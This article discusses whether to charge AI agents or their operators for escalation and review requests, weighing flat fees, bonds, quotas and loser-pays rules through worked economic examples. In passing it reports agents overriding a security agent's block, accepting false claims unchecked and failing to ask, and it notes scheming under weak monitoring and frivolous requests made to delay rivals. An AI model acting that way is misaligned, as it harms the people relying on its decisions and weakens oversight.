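# Charging AI agents for escalation and review: fees, bonds and loser-pays rules

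## What does it mean to charge an AI agent for escalation or review?

An AI agent is a software system built around a language model that works through a task in repeated steps. It plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, reads the result and plans again. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for its costs. An agent can escalate when a decision goes beyond what its operator wants it to settle alone. Escalating means passing a decision, question or warning to a reviewer, which can be a human, a panel or another automated system. An agent can also make a review request, which asks a reviewer to check or overturn something that someone else has decided, produced or claimed.

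Charging an AI agent for escalation or review means attaching a cost to its requests, so that the agent or its operator has a reason to weigh each one before making it. Designers consider this because software can generate far more requests than reviewers can carefully review. A charge might deter requests that are not worth reading, but it might also deter the most important ones.

Charging AI agents for escalation or review is still mostly a proposal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and prioritising human work across institutions. Reviewers' time is also a resource that many agents can want at once. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists existing protocols that let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but none that decides who gets the resource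 when many agents want it.

### A dispute over $428

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate files, tools and instructions had to interact. In one simulated case, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent disagree over a delivery, and a platform's agent, which holds the buyer's $428 in escrow, must decide whether it may release the money.

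The seller's agent reported that the parcel had arrived and that its destination ZIP code matched the order. The buyer's agent gave a different tracking number, with a carrier's note that the parcel had gone to the wrong address. Under the platform's policy, the seller could not be paid if the tracking numbers conflicted, and the buyer could get a refund only if the seller's record showed a destination other than the buyer's. The platform's agent accepted the seller's agent's claim about the ZIP code and kept the money on hold. The seller's record actually listed a different ZIP code from the order, so the buyer should have received a refund.

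Suppose the platform had a reviewer whom its agent could ask for guidance or permission. The agent could have asked whether it may issue a refund when only one side's word supports the deciding fact. Such requests are already an ordinary part of agent design. Under a rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates when its chance of success falls below a threshold, when an action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds what it may spend alone. Even without a fee, asking can delay the work, because in designs such as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) the agent stops until the answer arrives.

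The buyer's agent could have challenged the seller's claim and asked the reviewer to compare it with the record. Such challenges are likely to become common in commerce. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), card-network rules now cover purchases by agents, and a dispute can depend on what the agent saw and accepted. The agent's own record is often the only one of the terms it was shown, which makes the challenge harder to judge.

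Either agent could also have warned the platform that the seller was filing false delivery data. A warning of harm or misconduct may help later buyers far more than the buyer whose agent sends it. To be effective, it also needs some authority behind it. In another scenario that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, an agent responsible for security marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", and the agent in charge of the release shipped the package anyway.

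These differences limit what a charge can do. The rules can make the loser of a challenge pay, because a challenge has two sides and normally ends in a ruling, but a request for permission has no losing side. Whoever pays to send a warning may get nothing back, since the benefit goes to people outside the exchange.

### Forms of charge

Most of the instruments come from courts, markets and the management of queues.

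| Instrument | Who pays | When | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | The requester | On filing, with no refund whatever the outcome | The reviewer or the platform |
| Bond | The requester, as a deposit | On filing; the deposit comes back if the reviewer upholds the claim | If the claim fails: the platform, the reviewer or the other side, depending on the rules |
| Loser-pays rule | The losing side, for both sides' costs | After the ruling | The winning side |
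| One-way fee-shifting | Only one side is ever liable for the other's costs, and only when it loses | After the ruling | The side that the rule protects |
| Quota | Nobody pays money; each request uses up part of a fixed allowance | On filing | Nobody |
| Priority price | A requester who wants an earlier place in the queue | On joining the queue | The reviewer or the platform |

Fee-shifting rules make one side pay the other's costs depending on the outcome. Lawyers call the loser-pays rule the English rule, and the rule that each side pays its own costs the American rule. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that anyone who disputes an agent's finished work post a bond equal to the agent's own. As an example of a quota, *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites the preprint server arXiv, which in 2026 limited each submitter to two papers a month.

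An operator can charge an agent in something other than money, by giving it a budget of questions or computing time and deducting from it at each request. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one human. The software that schedules the agents puts a price on each question based on how long it would keep the other agents waiting. Nobody pays this price, but it changes the schedule. When the human was available only a quarter of the time and searching for the answer was expensive, language-model agents under this scheme asked 3.0 questions per batch of four tasks, compared with 4.0 under a scheme that ignored the waiting.

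A charge can also be applied during training, as a penalty that shapes the agent's later behaviour. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters by deducting 0.1 points for each irrelevant or repeated question and adding 0.3 for each useful one. At the end of a task, the model earned a further reward for the share of missing information it had uncovered. It then asked better questions and completed more tasks that it had not seen in training. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what a charge would do alone, because the model was also rewarded for useful questions.

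Whether a price is needed at all depends on whose costs the agent already counts. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reduces the choice to two numbers, the labour cost of a review and the larger cost of a wrong action. An agent that is right with probability *p* should escalate when (1 − *p*) × error cost is greater than review cost, that is, when

*p* < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost).

If a review costs $5 and a mistake costs $50, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 90% likely to be right. This assumes that the same person bears both costs. If the reviewer works for someone else, an agent that counts only its own operator's costs will ignore the $5 and escalate at the slightest doubt. A $5 fee restores the 90% threshold. A $15 fee lowers it to 70%, so an agent with a 25% chance of being wrong acts alone, accepting an expected loss of $12.50 to avoid a $5 review. Even a $5 fee is too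 high for an agent that already counts the reviewer's time, because it then counts the same cost twice.

### Two errors, and why counting requests does not separate them

A frivolous request is one that an accurate reviewer would probably reject, and that an agent makes because asking costs it little or because the request burdens others. Such requests take time from other cases and, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, help tire the reviewer into approving without looking. A legitimate request is one that an accurate reviewer would uphold, or whose review is worth more to everyone affected than it costs. If the agent fails to make a legitimate request, the mistake goes through.

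Trinh and colleagues built a test that measures both. They took 300 programming and database tasks, removed or muddled three to five pieces of essential information in each, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated human. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that were relevant to a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolved. An agent that fills four of five gaps by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. The test combines the two using the harmonic mean, which a very low value on either measure pulls down, so this agent scores 14.5%.

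The results on the database tasks show that the number of questions a model asks reveals little. Of the questions asked by two models from early 2026, 55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's and 54% of Claude Opus 4.6's were relevant. But Codex resolved only 14% of the gaps, while Opus resolved 61%. Codex solved 5% of the tasks within three attempts and Opus solved 39%, although each could solve more than 85% with full information. A manager who saw only the questions would think Codex was as sensible as Opus and much less demanding, even though nearly all of Codex's failures came from questions it did not ask.

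The same holds when a charge is introduced and requests fall by half. The lost requests may have been unnecessary, or they may have been the agents' only chance to catch a mistake. A higher success rate among the remaining requests does not show which, because a charge that removes nine weak requests and one vital one will also raise that rate. To find out, someone has to examine decisions for which no agent requested review. Trinh and colleagues could calculate recall because they had planted the gaps themselves. A platform in daily operation has no list of gaps to check against, so it would have to sample those decisions.

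More requests are not always a bad sign. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent that can do other work while it waits should sometimes ask earlier. In the same model, letting agents withdraw questions they have since answered themselves can raise the number of questions while lowering total cost.

There is some reason to worry more about agents staying silent than about frivolous requests. The agents in the tests by Trinh and colleagues paid nothing to ask, and still missed most of the gaps on the programming tasks. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that training that rewards agreement and obedience may leave an agent reluctant to challenge a request. A charge would add to that reluctance. Still, if asking were free and delay hurt a rival, an operator could easily instruct its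 agents to make a flood of frivolous requests.

### Why interests differ, and what rules can do about it

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), the two want different things, and the principal cannot see everything. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Some information is hidden from the principal before the work starts, such as how capable or trustworthy an agent is, and some actions are hidden afterwards, such as what the agent read, tried or left out of its report. The agency loss is the gap between what the principal wanted and what it got.

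The escrow case involves several such relationships. The buyer's operator wants its $428 back and would gain from a free challenge even if the claim were weak. The platform wants correct rulings, but also a short queue. The buyer's agent may serve neither aim well. Trinh and colleagues point out that standard agent tests score a lucky guess the same as an answer obtained by asking, so an agent developed against those tests has little reason to ask, even when its operator would want it to.

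Rauba and colleagues go further and treat scheming, the covert pursuit of an agent's own goals, as a predictable response to weak monitoring. Charges are worth examining even without scheming, as long as agents have separate operators with separate interests. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, observe that an organisation running every agent in a system can set the rules for all of them, but loses that control once its agents deal with other organisations' agents. A manager who receives too many questions from agents inside the company can rewrite their instructions, but a price is one of the few ways to limit questions from another company's agents.

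Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to design such rules. The designer works out how self-interested participants will act under different rules, then chooses rules that lead to the result the designer wants. Rauba and colleagues divide the rules into a decision rule, which determines what happens, and a transfer rule, which determines who pays whom. They illustrate the transfer rule with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard an employee works. A rich find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one-third to two-thirds. On a fixed wage, the employee has no reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a rich find makes hard work worthwhile for the employee and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

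For escalation, the most useful tool of this kind is screening, which means setting terms so that requesters with strong cases come forward and those with weak ones stay away. Suppose that the buyer's agent must post a $50 bond to challenge the hold on the $428. With a 90% chance of winning, the challenge is worth about $380 on average. With a 5% chance, it loses about $26 on average, whereas without the bond it would gain about $21. The filing threshold, the lowest chance of success at which filing is worthwhile, is a little over 10%. The platform does not need to know how strong the case is, because the choice to file is already some evidence of its strength.

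That calculation assumes that the reviewer rules accurately, the agent can estimate its own chances, and the operator has $50 to tie up. It also assumes that the agent responds to money. Rauba and colleagues defend this last assumption by arguing that developers train these systems to optimise an objective, so the economist's model of a rational actor fits them better than it fits people. But that objective may not have included fees, in which case mentioning a $50 bond in the agent's instructions doesn't give it an incentive to avoid losing the money.

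## Does a flat fee remove weak requests or only small ones?

Assume for now that an agent responds to money as its operator would. It then makes a request only when the expected gain covers the cost. Let *q* be the chance that the reviewer upholds the request, *v* the operator's gain if that happens, *k* the cost of preparing the request and *F* a flat fee. The operator pays *k* + *F* for certain and receives *v* with probability *q*, so asking pays only if

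*qv* ≥ *k* + *F*.

Dividing by *v* gives the filing threshold, (*k* + *F*) ÷ *v*. This threshold falls as the gain rises, so under a flat fee an agent needs much stronger grounds to file a small request than a large one.

With a $10 fee and no preparation cost, an agent that is 90% sure a seller has overcharged its operator by $8 does not file, because its expected gain of $7.20 is less than the fee. An agent with a 15% chance of winning $100 does file, because its expected gain is $15. The fee has therefore removed the stronger request and kept the weaker one.

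| Gain if the reviewer upholds the request | Lowest chance of success at which a $10 fee is worth paying |
|---|---|
| $8 | None: even a certain win loses $2 |
| $12.50 | 80% |
| $20 | 50% |
| $100 | 10% |
| $428 | 2.3% |

A fee above $15 would stop the weak $100 request. It would also stop every request for $15 or less, including those certain to succeed.

Preparation costs have the same effect even without a fee. *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of a lawsuit that takes 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour. Someone certain to win still won't sue over a loss of less than $5,000.

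### When the stakes are equal

A flat fee separates strong requests from weak ones when every requester has the same amount to gain. In Shavell's example, winning an appeal is worth $100,000 to the litigant. The appeals court reverses 80% of mistaken decisions and 30% of correct ones, so an appeal is worth $80,000 on average after a mistaken decision and $30,000 after a correct one. If preparing the appeal costs $10,000, a $40,000 fee raises the total to $50,000, and litigants appeal only mistaken decisions. If preparing it costs $100,000, the state has to pay a subsidy of about $50,000 to get the same result.

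Shavell (1995) had already explained why this is attractive in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. Litigants often know when a court has made a mistake. If the only litigants who appeal are those who know of a mistake, the higher court can correct errors without reopening every case.

With Shavell's percentages, a single fee works only if the largest stake is less than about 2.7 times the smallest, because the total cost must be more than 30% of the largest stake and less than 80% of the smallest. A single fee therefore fails in the example of the $8 and $100 requests, where the larger stake is 12.5 times the smaller.

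A platform could instead charge a percentage of the amount in dispute. If the fee is half the amount and preparation costs nothing, a request of any size is worth making only when its chance of winning is above 50%. But the buyer in the escrow case would pay $214 to recover $428, losing half the money even after winning. That is one reason to make charges depend on the outcome, as loser-pays rules do. The platform must also know the true stake to set the right fee. It can see the $428 but not what a seller gains when a long dispute ties up a competitor's money.

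Shavell's result also depends on requesters being able to recognise errors and on the reviewer judging each case on its record. If the reviewer assumed that only victims of error would pay the fee, and so upheld every request, litigants with weak cases would start paying too. An automated reviewer therefore shouldn't count payment in a claim's favour.

Reviewers can also screen for merit directly by taking a brief look at each request before deciding whether to accept it. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) finds that this kind of discretionary review is best for appeals with a middling chance of success. Even a brief look takes time, though, which is a drawback when the reviewer is overloaded.

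### What a request is worth to everyone else

Suppressing the $8 request makes sense if a review costs the platform $10 and the request affects nobody else. The reviewer would probably uphold the request, but the platform would spend $10 for an expected gain of $7.20.

The best argument for a flat fee is that it pays for the reviewer's time and makes the requester take that time into account. Shavell compares this to a farmer who uses a government veterinarian. If the farmer pays for the vet's time, he calls the vet only when the visit is worth more to him than it costs. Because the benefit to the farmer is also the benefit to society, his decision is right for society too.

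Shavell (1982) argued in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit in a Costly Legal System* that the person who sues doesn't receive all the benefits or bear all the costs of the suit. A plaintiff ignores the defendant's legal costs and the court's, which encourages too many suits, but also ignores the suit's effect on other people's behaviour, which can lead to too few. Shavell (1997) extended the argument to decisions about settling and about spending at trial.

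Shavell illustrates the second problem with accidents that cost each victim $1,000. A $10 precaution would reduce the chance of an accident from 10% to 1%. Suing costs the victim $3,000 and defending costs the injurer $2,000. No victim sues, so no injurer takes the precaution, and the expected loss is $100. If victims did sue, injurers would take the precaution, and the expected total would fall to $70, which is the $10 precaution plus a 1% chance of $6,000 in losses and legal costs. The suits would benefit society even though each one costs five times the victim's loss.

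The same thing can happen with the $8 overcharge. If a seller's agent overcharges 10,000 buyers by $8 each, the seller gains $80,000. With a $10 fee, no buyer's agent has a reason to object. Each missing request looks too small to matter, but together the requests would have given the seller's operator a reason to fix or restrain its agent.

To compare the two points of view, let *s* be the total gain to everyone affected if the reviewer upholds the request, and *c* the cost of the review. The request is worth making if

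*qs* ≥ *k* + *c*.

The agent makes it if *qv* ≥ *k* + *F*. Setting the fee equal to the cost of review makes the two conditions match only when *v* equals *s*. In general, the charge that would make the agent weigh the request correctly is

*F* = *c* − *q*(*s* − *v*).

Suppose a delivery agent finds an error in a shared address directory. The error will cost its own operator $2 and other operators $200. A review costs $10, and the reviewer has a 90% chance of agreeing with the agent. The request is worth about $182 to all the operators combined but only $1.80 to the agent's own operator, so a $10 fee would deter the agent from making it. The formula puts the right charge at −$170, which means paying the agent to ask, but dropping the fee would be enough if the request cost less than $1.80 to prepare. If it cost $5, the platform would have to pay at least $3.20.

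The formula can also give a charge well above the cost of review. Suppose a buyer's agent has an even chance of winning $100 from a seller, and the ruling would only move money between them without improving anyone's conduct. Then *s* is zero, and the right charge is $60. With a $10 fee, the agent would still expect to make $40 from a dispute that costs the platform $10 and has no overall benefit.

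A platform rarely knows *q* or *s*, so it can't calculate this charge for each request. Shavell concludes that there is no simple solution for lawsuits either, because a court would have to know how much each suit deters. But he considers it feasible to set policy for broad categories of cases. He suspects, for example, that car accidents lead to too many suits, because the risk of injury, fines and criminal penalties already gives drivers strong reasons to be careful. By the same reasoning, a fee does more damage where review is the only check than where something else already discourages the error, such as a seller's fear of losing customers.

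Shavell also expects the private and social values to be closer in contract disputes, because the parties can settle the terms of review before anything goes wrong. Two operators that trade regularly could agree on a fee that suits them both, but they would have little reason to consider the other operators that rely on the same address directory.

### When a burden selects for merit

Charging money is only one way to make requesters reveal how much they want something. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) analysed how burdens and restrictions on public benefits can discourage people who don't need the benefits from claiming them. Economists call such burdens ordeals. Zeckhauser's *Strategic Sorting* describes them as a dead loss, because an hour in a queue takes time from the person waiting and benefits nobody else. The loss is justified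 only if it directs a scarce resource to people who get more value from it.

The theory of ordeals presumes that intended recipients are more willing to bear the burden. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) notes that ordeals can improve targeting when they burden unintended recipients more. For review requests, willingness to pay a fee must therefore rise with the merit of the request, not just with the money at stake.

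This condition can fail even among people. Hanna, Alatas and colleagues (2012) point out in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* that time spent applying for aid costs the rich more in lost earnings but may hurt the poor more. They tested the idea in 400 Indonesian villages and found that having to apply could lead people to select themselves, but a heavier burden added costs without necessarily improving the selection.

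The usual ordeals, such as long forms and queues, are likely to work badly on AI agents. An agent can fill in a long form with almost no effort. A queue would favour the agents with the least urgent problems, because an agent whose task has no deadline can wait for days, while one dealing with a failing server cannot.

Asking for evidence is more promising, because evidence can be harder to produce when the claim is false. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) models applicants who can submit their true score for free or falsify it at a cost. That cost depends on the true score and on traits such as skill at gaming the system. In several of the paper's settings, the best rule for approving applicants includes costly screening. In the escrow case, a buyer who invents a complaint has to forge the carrier's note that a buyer whose parcel went astray already has.

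This works only as long as forgery is hard. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* notes that the ability to manipulate evidence changes how hard it is to qualify without changing how suitable the applicant is. It proposes a mechanism that admits applicants with high observable quality directly and offers the rest an optional route based on a report. Similarly, a platform could accept any request that matches a carrier's signed record and set a further requirement only for the others.

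### Unequal budgets and worse service

In practice, the $10 fee is a much heavier burden for an agent that has nearly used up its budget, though the analysis so far has treated it as the same for every operator. Let *h* be the value of the other work an agent gives up for each dollar it pays. The agent then files only if *qv* ≥ *k* + *hF*.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of recovering $60, but paying the $10 fee would force it to drop another task worth $60, so its *h* is 6. The request is worth $54 on average, less than the task it would lose, so the agent doesn't file. A well-funded agent with a 15% chance of winning $100 still files, because its request is worth $15 on average, more than the fee. An agent with only $5 left can't file, however strong its case.

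The platform can't correct for this by watching who pays, because a requester with a high cost of paying behaves exactly like one with a low cost of paying and proportionally less to gain (Tokarski 2025, *Screening with Tolls and Damages*). For example, the agent with $60 at stake and an *h* of 6 makes the same choice as one with $10 at stake and plenty of money.

Tokarski mainly asks whether to limit demand by charging people or by making the service worse. A toll is a burden that doesn't depend on how much someone values the service, such as a payment or a form. Damage is a loss of quality or a delay, which is a greater burden on those who value the service more.

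Suppose a human review is worth $100 to one agent, $60 to another and $20 to a third, and the reviewer can take only two of them. Each agent could instead use a free automated check worth $15. A $5 toll is just enough to make the third agent indifferent between the review and the check, and it leaves the others with $95 and $55. Cutting the quality of the human review by a quarter would also make the third agent indifferent, but it would leave the others with $75 and $45, and the platform would lose the $10 in tolls.

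Tokarski proves this more generally for one scarce service, assuming that everyone values the alternative equally, a given toll costs everyone the same, and the designer doesn't use lotteries. For any scheme that damages the service, another scheme uses only tolls and leaves nobody worse off. This is a good argument for charging a fee instead of deliberately delaying reviews. It doesn't show that the fee selects for merit, because the $100 in the example could be a 10% chance of winning $1,000.

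The result can fail when there are two scarce services, such as a quick human check and an expert panel. If agents that value one highly tend to value the other less, tolls alone are likely to be best. If the same agents value both highly, it can help to offer a slower version of one service at a lower price. The discount goes mostly to agents with modest needs that were already using that service, and it attracts relatively few newcomers. Agents with urgent cases may well value both kinds of review highly, so this second case could easily apply to a platform that offers both.

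Tokarski also allows a toll to burden some people more than others. The choice between tolls and damage still depends on the same forces, once the designer gives more weight to those whom tolls burden more. But a better way of limiting demand still excludes the agent with a strong $60 claim and no money. To include that agent, the platform would need to waive the fee or give each operator some free requests.

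### When nobody knows how cost relates to merit

A platform may not know whether the agents that find a burden easy to bear have better or worse claims. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a similar problem, where a scarce good goes to people who are willing to wait. The planner knows how long people will wait and the average cost of an hour, but not whether the patient people have high or low costs. Kang proves that a lottery with no waiting gives the planner the best worst-case result.

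Suppose, for example, there are enough reviews for half the agents. Half the agents would wait up to five hours for a review, and the rest would wait up to one hour. If the wait were just over an hour, only the agents willing to wait up to five hours would get reviews.

- If an hour costs every agent $10, a review is worth $50 to the patient agents and $10 to the others. The queue produces an average gain of about $20 per agent, after subtracting the cost of waiting. A lottery produces $15.
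- If an hour costs the patient agents $1 and the others $19, the average cost is still $10, but a review is now worth $5 to the patient agents and $19 to the others. The queue produces about $2 per agent, and a lottery produces $6.

The planner sees the same behaviour in both cases. In the second, the patient agents wait because they lose little by waiting, so the queue gives the reviews to the agents that benefit least. A lottery protects against this, but it gives a worse result in the first case.

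Kang suggests that arbitration and settlement may both be responses to uncertainty about how the cost of litigation relates to the strength of a claim. A platform whose agents have unequal budgets faces a similar uncertainty. If well-funded operators tend to have weaker claims, a fee that only they can afford will fill the reviewer's time with weaker requests.

But Kang assumes that the burden is pure waste, so the result counts more heavily against queues and pointless paperwork than against fees, which at least pay for reviewers. Kang also assumes that the planner cares only about the worst case and learns nothing about the relationship. A platform can learn about it by reviewing a random sample of decisions for free and comparing the errors it finds among rich and poor operators.

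Tokarski notes that unsuccessful applicants in a lottery may enter again through proxies, and an operator could do this easily by running a thousand copies of its agent. So a lottery for reviews would need a limit on entries per operator. Reviewers would also spend as much time on weak requests as on strong ones.

Kang's main analysis does include payments, and it gives some support to a flat fee. It concerns activities that harm others, as requests do when they take up a reviewer's time. The planner knows how much people want to do the activity and the average harm per unit, but not who causes the most harm. If the keenest users tend to cause less harm per unit, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is a uniform charge equal to the average harm. If they tend to cause more, or if the planner doesn't know, that policy is a cap on how much anyone may do.

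For review requests, the choice between a uniform fee and a cap depends partly on why some operators ask more often than others. A uniform fee is reasonable if they ask often because they handle difficult work and prepare their requests well. If the cause is that their agents are careless or want to delay a rival, a cap is safer, and it lets an operator with one small, strong request ask for free.

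## How do loser-pays rules change who asks for review?

A requester pays a flat fee whether it wins or loses. Under a loser-pays rule, only the loser pays, so a requester's expected charge falls as its case gets stronger.

In *Suit, Settlement, and Trial*, Shavell (1982) compared when people would sue and when they would settle under the American rule, the loser-pays rule and two forms of one-way fee-shifting.

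### Four filing thresholds

The claimant is the side that asks for review, and the respondent is its opponent. *V* is the amount in dispute, *p* is the claimant's chance of winning, and *c* is the amount each side spends on arguing its case. (In the flat-fee formulas, *c* was the cost of the review.) We assume for now that the claimant cares only about its average result and that every request ends in a ruling.

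Under the American rule, the claimant spends *c* whether it wins or loses, so asking is worthwhile if *pV* ≥ *c*. Under the loser-pays rule, it spends nothing if it wins and 2*c* if it loses, so asking is worthwhile if *pV* ≥ (1 − *p*) × 2*c*. Solving each inequality for *p* gives the filing threshold under that rule, and the same steps work for one-way fee-shifting.

| Rule | Claimant's costs if it wins | Claimant's costs if it loses | Filing threshold |
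|---|---|---|---|
| American | *c* | *c* | *c* ÷ *V* |
| Loser-pays | None | 2*c* | 2*c* ÷ (*V* + 2*c*) |
| Only the claimant can recover costs | None | *c* | *c* ÷ (*V* + *c*) |
| Only the respondent can recover costs | *c* | 2*c* | 2*c* ÷ (*V* + *c*) |

The American and loser-pays thresholds are equal when *V* = 2*c*, where both are 50%. A claimant with even odds expects to pay *c* under either rule, because under loser-pays it pays 2*c* half the time. With better odds it expects to pay less under loser-pays, and with worse odds it expects to pay more. When the stake is below 2*c*, only claims with better than even odds can be worth making, so loser-pays lowers the threshold. When the stake is above 2*c*, claims near the threshold have worse than even odds, so loser-pays raises the threshold.

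The next table shows the claimant's expected gain from each of four requests if each side spends $20. The claimant asks for review only where the expected gain is positive.

| Request | American | Loser-pays | Only claimant recovers | Only respondent recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $100 | +$70 | +$86 | +$88 | +$68 |
| 90% chance of $20 | −$2 | +$14 | +$16 | −$4 |
| 25% chance of $100 | +$5 | −$5 | +$10 | −$10 |
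| 25% chance of $20 | −$15 | −$25 | −$10 | −$30 |

The American rule has the same bad result as a flat fee, because the claimant drops the strong $20 request and makes the weak $100 one. Under loser-pays, the claimant makes the strong request and drops the weak one. If only the claimant can recover costs, the claimant still makes the strong $20 request, but the weak $100 one becomes more attractive. If only the respondent can recover costs, the claimant makes neither request.

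Olson and Bernstein (1996), in *Loser-Pays*, make the same point about courts. They expect the rule to discourage speculative suits and make small valid claims affordable. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that claimants in Florida malpractice suits won more often at trial under loser-pays, which gives some support to the idea that the rule selects for stronger claims.

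Loser-pays still does little to deter requests for large sums that are unlikely to succeed. If each side's costs are $20, a $1,000 request is worth making whenever the chance of winning is above 3.8%. A claimant with a 5% chance would gain $12 on average.

### What reviewer error does to the strong small request

The 90% chance of winning in the table holds only if the reviewer is accurate. Suppose the claim has a 90% chance of being valid, but the reviewer wrongly rejects a third of valid claims. The chance of winning falls to 60%. Under loser-pays, the $20 request now brings in $12 and costs $16 on average, so the claimant doesn't ask for review. The strong $100 request is still worth $44 on average.

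A wrong rejection costs the claimant more under this rule because the claimant loses the stake and pays both sides' costs. For the $20 request, the difference between winning and losing is $60, compared with $20 under the American rule. The request stops being worthwhile once the reviewer wrongly rejects about 26% of valid claims. If only the claimant can recover costs, the request is still worthwhile even at the one-third error rate, with an expected gain of $4.

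Reviewers who mistakenly uphold invalid claims bring back the weak requests that loser-pays was meant to deter. If the reviewer also upholds a fifth of invalid claims, the 25% request for $100 has about a 32% chance of winning and is worth making under loser-pays, while the strong $20 request, at 62%, still isn't.

A platform should therefore measure its reviewer's errors, especially on small claims, before it adopts loser-pays. Loser-pays is supposed to help small, strong claims, but a busy reviewer may well give a $20 dispute less attention than a $2,000 one.

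### Shifting costs only after a clear result

In *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, Bebchuk and Chang (1996) find that when claimants can't predict the outcome with certainty, neither the American rule nor loser-pays leads them to make the right decisions about suing. Frivolous suits can be profitable when costs are small relative to the stake, and people may not bring good suits when costs are relatively large. Bebchuk and Chang propose basing fee shifting on both who won and the margin of victory, meaning how strong the court finds the winning side's case to be.

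One version of loser-pays sets two cut-offs for the strength of a claim. A losing claimant pays both sides' costs only if its claim was clearly bad, and a losing respondent pays them only if the claim was clearly good. Between the cut-offs, each side pays its own costs. This should protect victims of reviewer error if most wrong rejections are close calls.

Suppose the strong $20 request, which has a 60% chance of winning, wins clearly 50% of the time, wins narrowly 10% of the time and loses narrowly 40% of the time. The claimant pays its own $20 in costs when the result is narrow, which is half the time, so its expected cost is $10. Its expected award is $12, so it expects to gain $2 and asks for review. Now suppose a weak $100 request wins narrowly 25% of the time, loses narrowly 15% of the time and loses badly 60% of the time. The expected cost is $32 and the expected award is $25, so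 the claimant doesn't ask.

Courts have long used cruder versions. *Optimal Fee-Shifting Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno, 2016) recounts that in ancient Athens a losing party paid a penalty only if it failed to win a minimum number of the jury's votes. American civil rights law has a lopsided version. Olson and Bernstein describe how the Supreme Court read the statutes so that winning plaintiffs nearly always recover their fees, while winning defendants recover theirs only if the suit was frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation. In the example, that rule would raise the value of the strong $20 request to $4 and still leave the weak $100 request with an expected loss of $2.

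Separately, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets judges penalise groundless filings. After rulemakers strengthened it in 1983, judges commonly set the penalty at what the other side had reasonably spent on its response. A 1993 amendment weakened the link between the penalty and that spending, and limited penalties to what would deter a repeat. Both versions apply only to clearly bad filings, so a party is not penalised just for losing.

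All of this requires a meaningful margin, and an automated reviewer's stated confidence would be a poor one. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where two language models debated questions about cause and effect, neither ever reported confidence below 60%. In 577 cases, the model that spoke first reported more than 90% confidence in a wrong answer that the debate later corrected. A platform that shifted costs whenever its reviewer reported high confidence would have charged some people who were right.

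A panel vote is closer to the Athenian rule and harder to inflate. But ten copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and their unanimous wrong vote would look like a clear defeat, so the panel needs members whose errors differ.

### Requests made for their nuisance value

Some claimants can get paid without winning, because the respondent will settle to avoid the cost of defending itself. Olson and Bernstein distinguish these nuisance claims from long shots, which attract claimants because of the possible award.

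Suppose a buyer's agent has a 5% chance of winning $100. Its claim costs $1 to prepare, but the seller would have to spend $20 to find records and respond. Under the American rule, the claim is worth $4 to the buyer, so the threat to pursue it is believable. The seller expects to lose $25 if the dispute goes ahead, so it would do better to settle for any amount below that.

Under loser-pays, the buyer expects to lose about $15 by going ahead, while the seller expects to lose only about $6. A seller that understands the buyer's position can refuse. This may be the best argument for loser-pays between agents, since a false claim can be much cheaper to make than to disprove.

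One-way fee-shifting in the claimant's favour doesn't help here, because the seller still can't recover its $20. Wagener (2003) examined this danger in American antitrust suits, where a claimant with an almost baseless case may threaten expensive demands for documents to extract a settlement. One-way fee-shifting protects small valid claims from reviewer error, but it also exposes the respondent to this tactic.

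Respondents can be a nuisance too. A seller that knows it owes the money may delay and demand more evidence, hoping the buyer gives up. Under loser-pays, it must eventually cover some of the costs of its delay. Olson and Bernstein would also apply the rule to each motion or demand, so that even the side that wins overall pays for the ones it should not have made.

### Optimism and settlement

Shavell's comparison becomes less favourable to loser-pays once the two sides can settle. Let *a* be the claimant's estimate of its own chance of winning and *b* the respondent's estimate of the claimant's chance. They can find a settlement that both prefer to a ruling if the gap between their estimates is small enough. In the version set out by Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, the conditions with equal costs are

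American rule: (*a* − *b*) × *V* ≤ 2*c*

Loser-pays rule: (*a* − *b*) × (*V* + 2*c*) ≤ 2*c*.

Under loser-pays, costs widen the gap between what two optimistic sides expect from a ruling, because each expects the other to pay them. For a $100 dispute with $20 of costs on each side, settlement is possible under the American rule if the two sides' estimates of the claimant's chance of winning differ by up to 40 percentage points. Under loser-pays, the limit is about 29 points. The rule may therefore bring better claims to the reviewer and still send more of them to a ruling.

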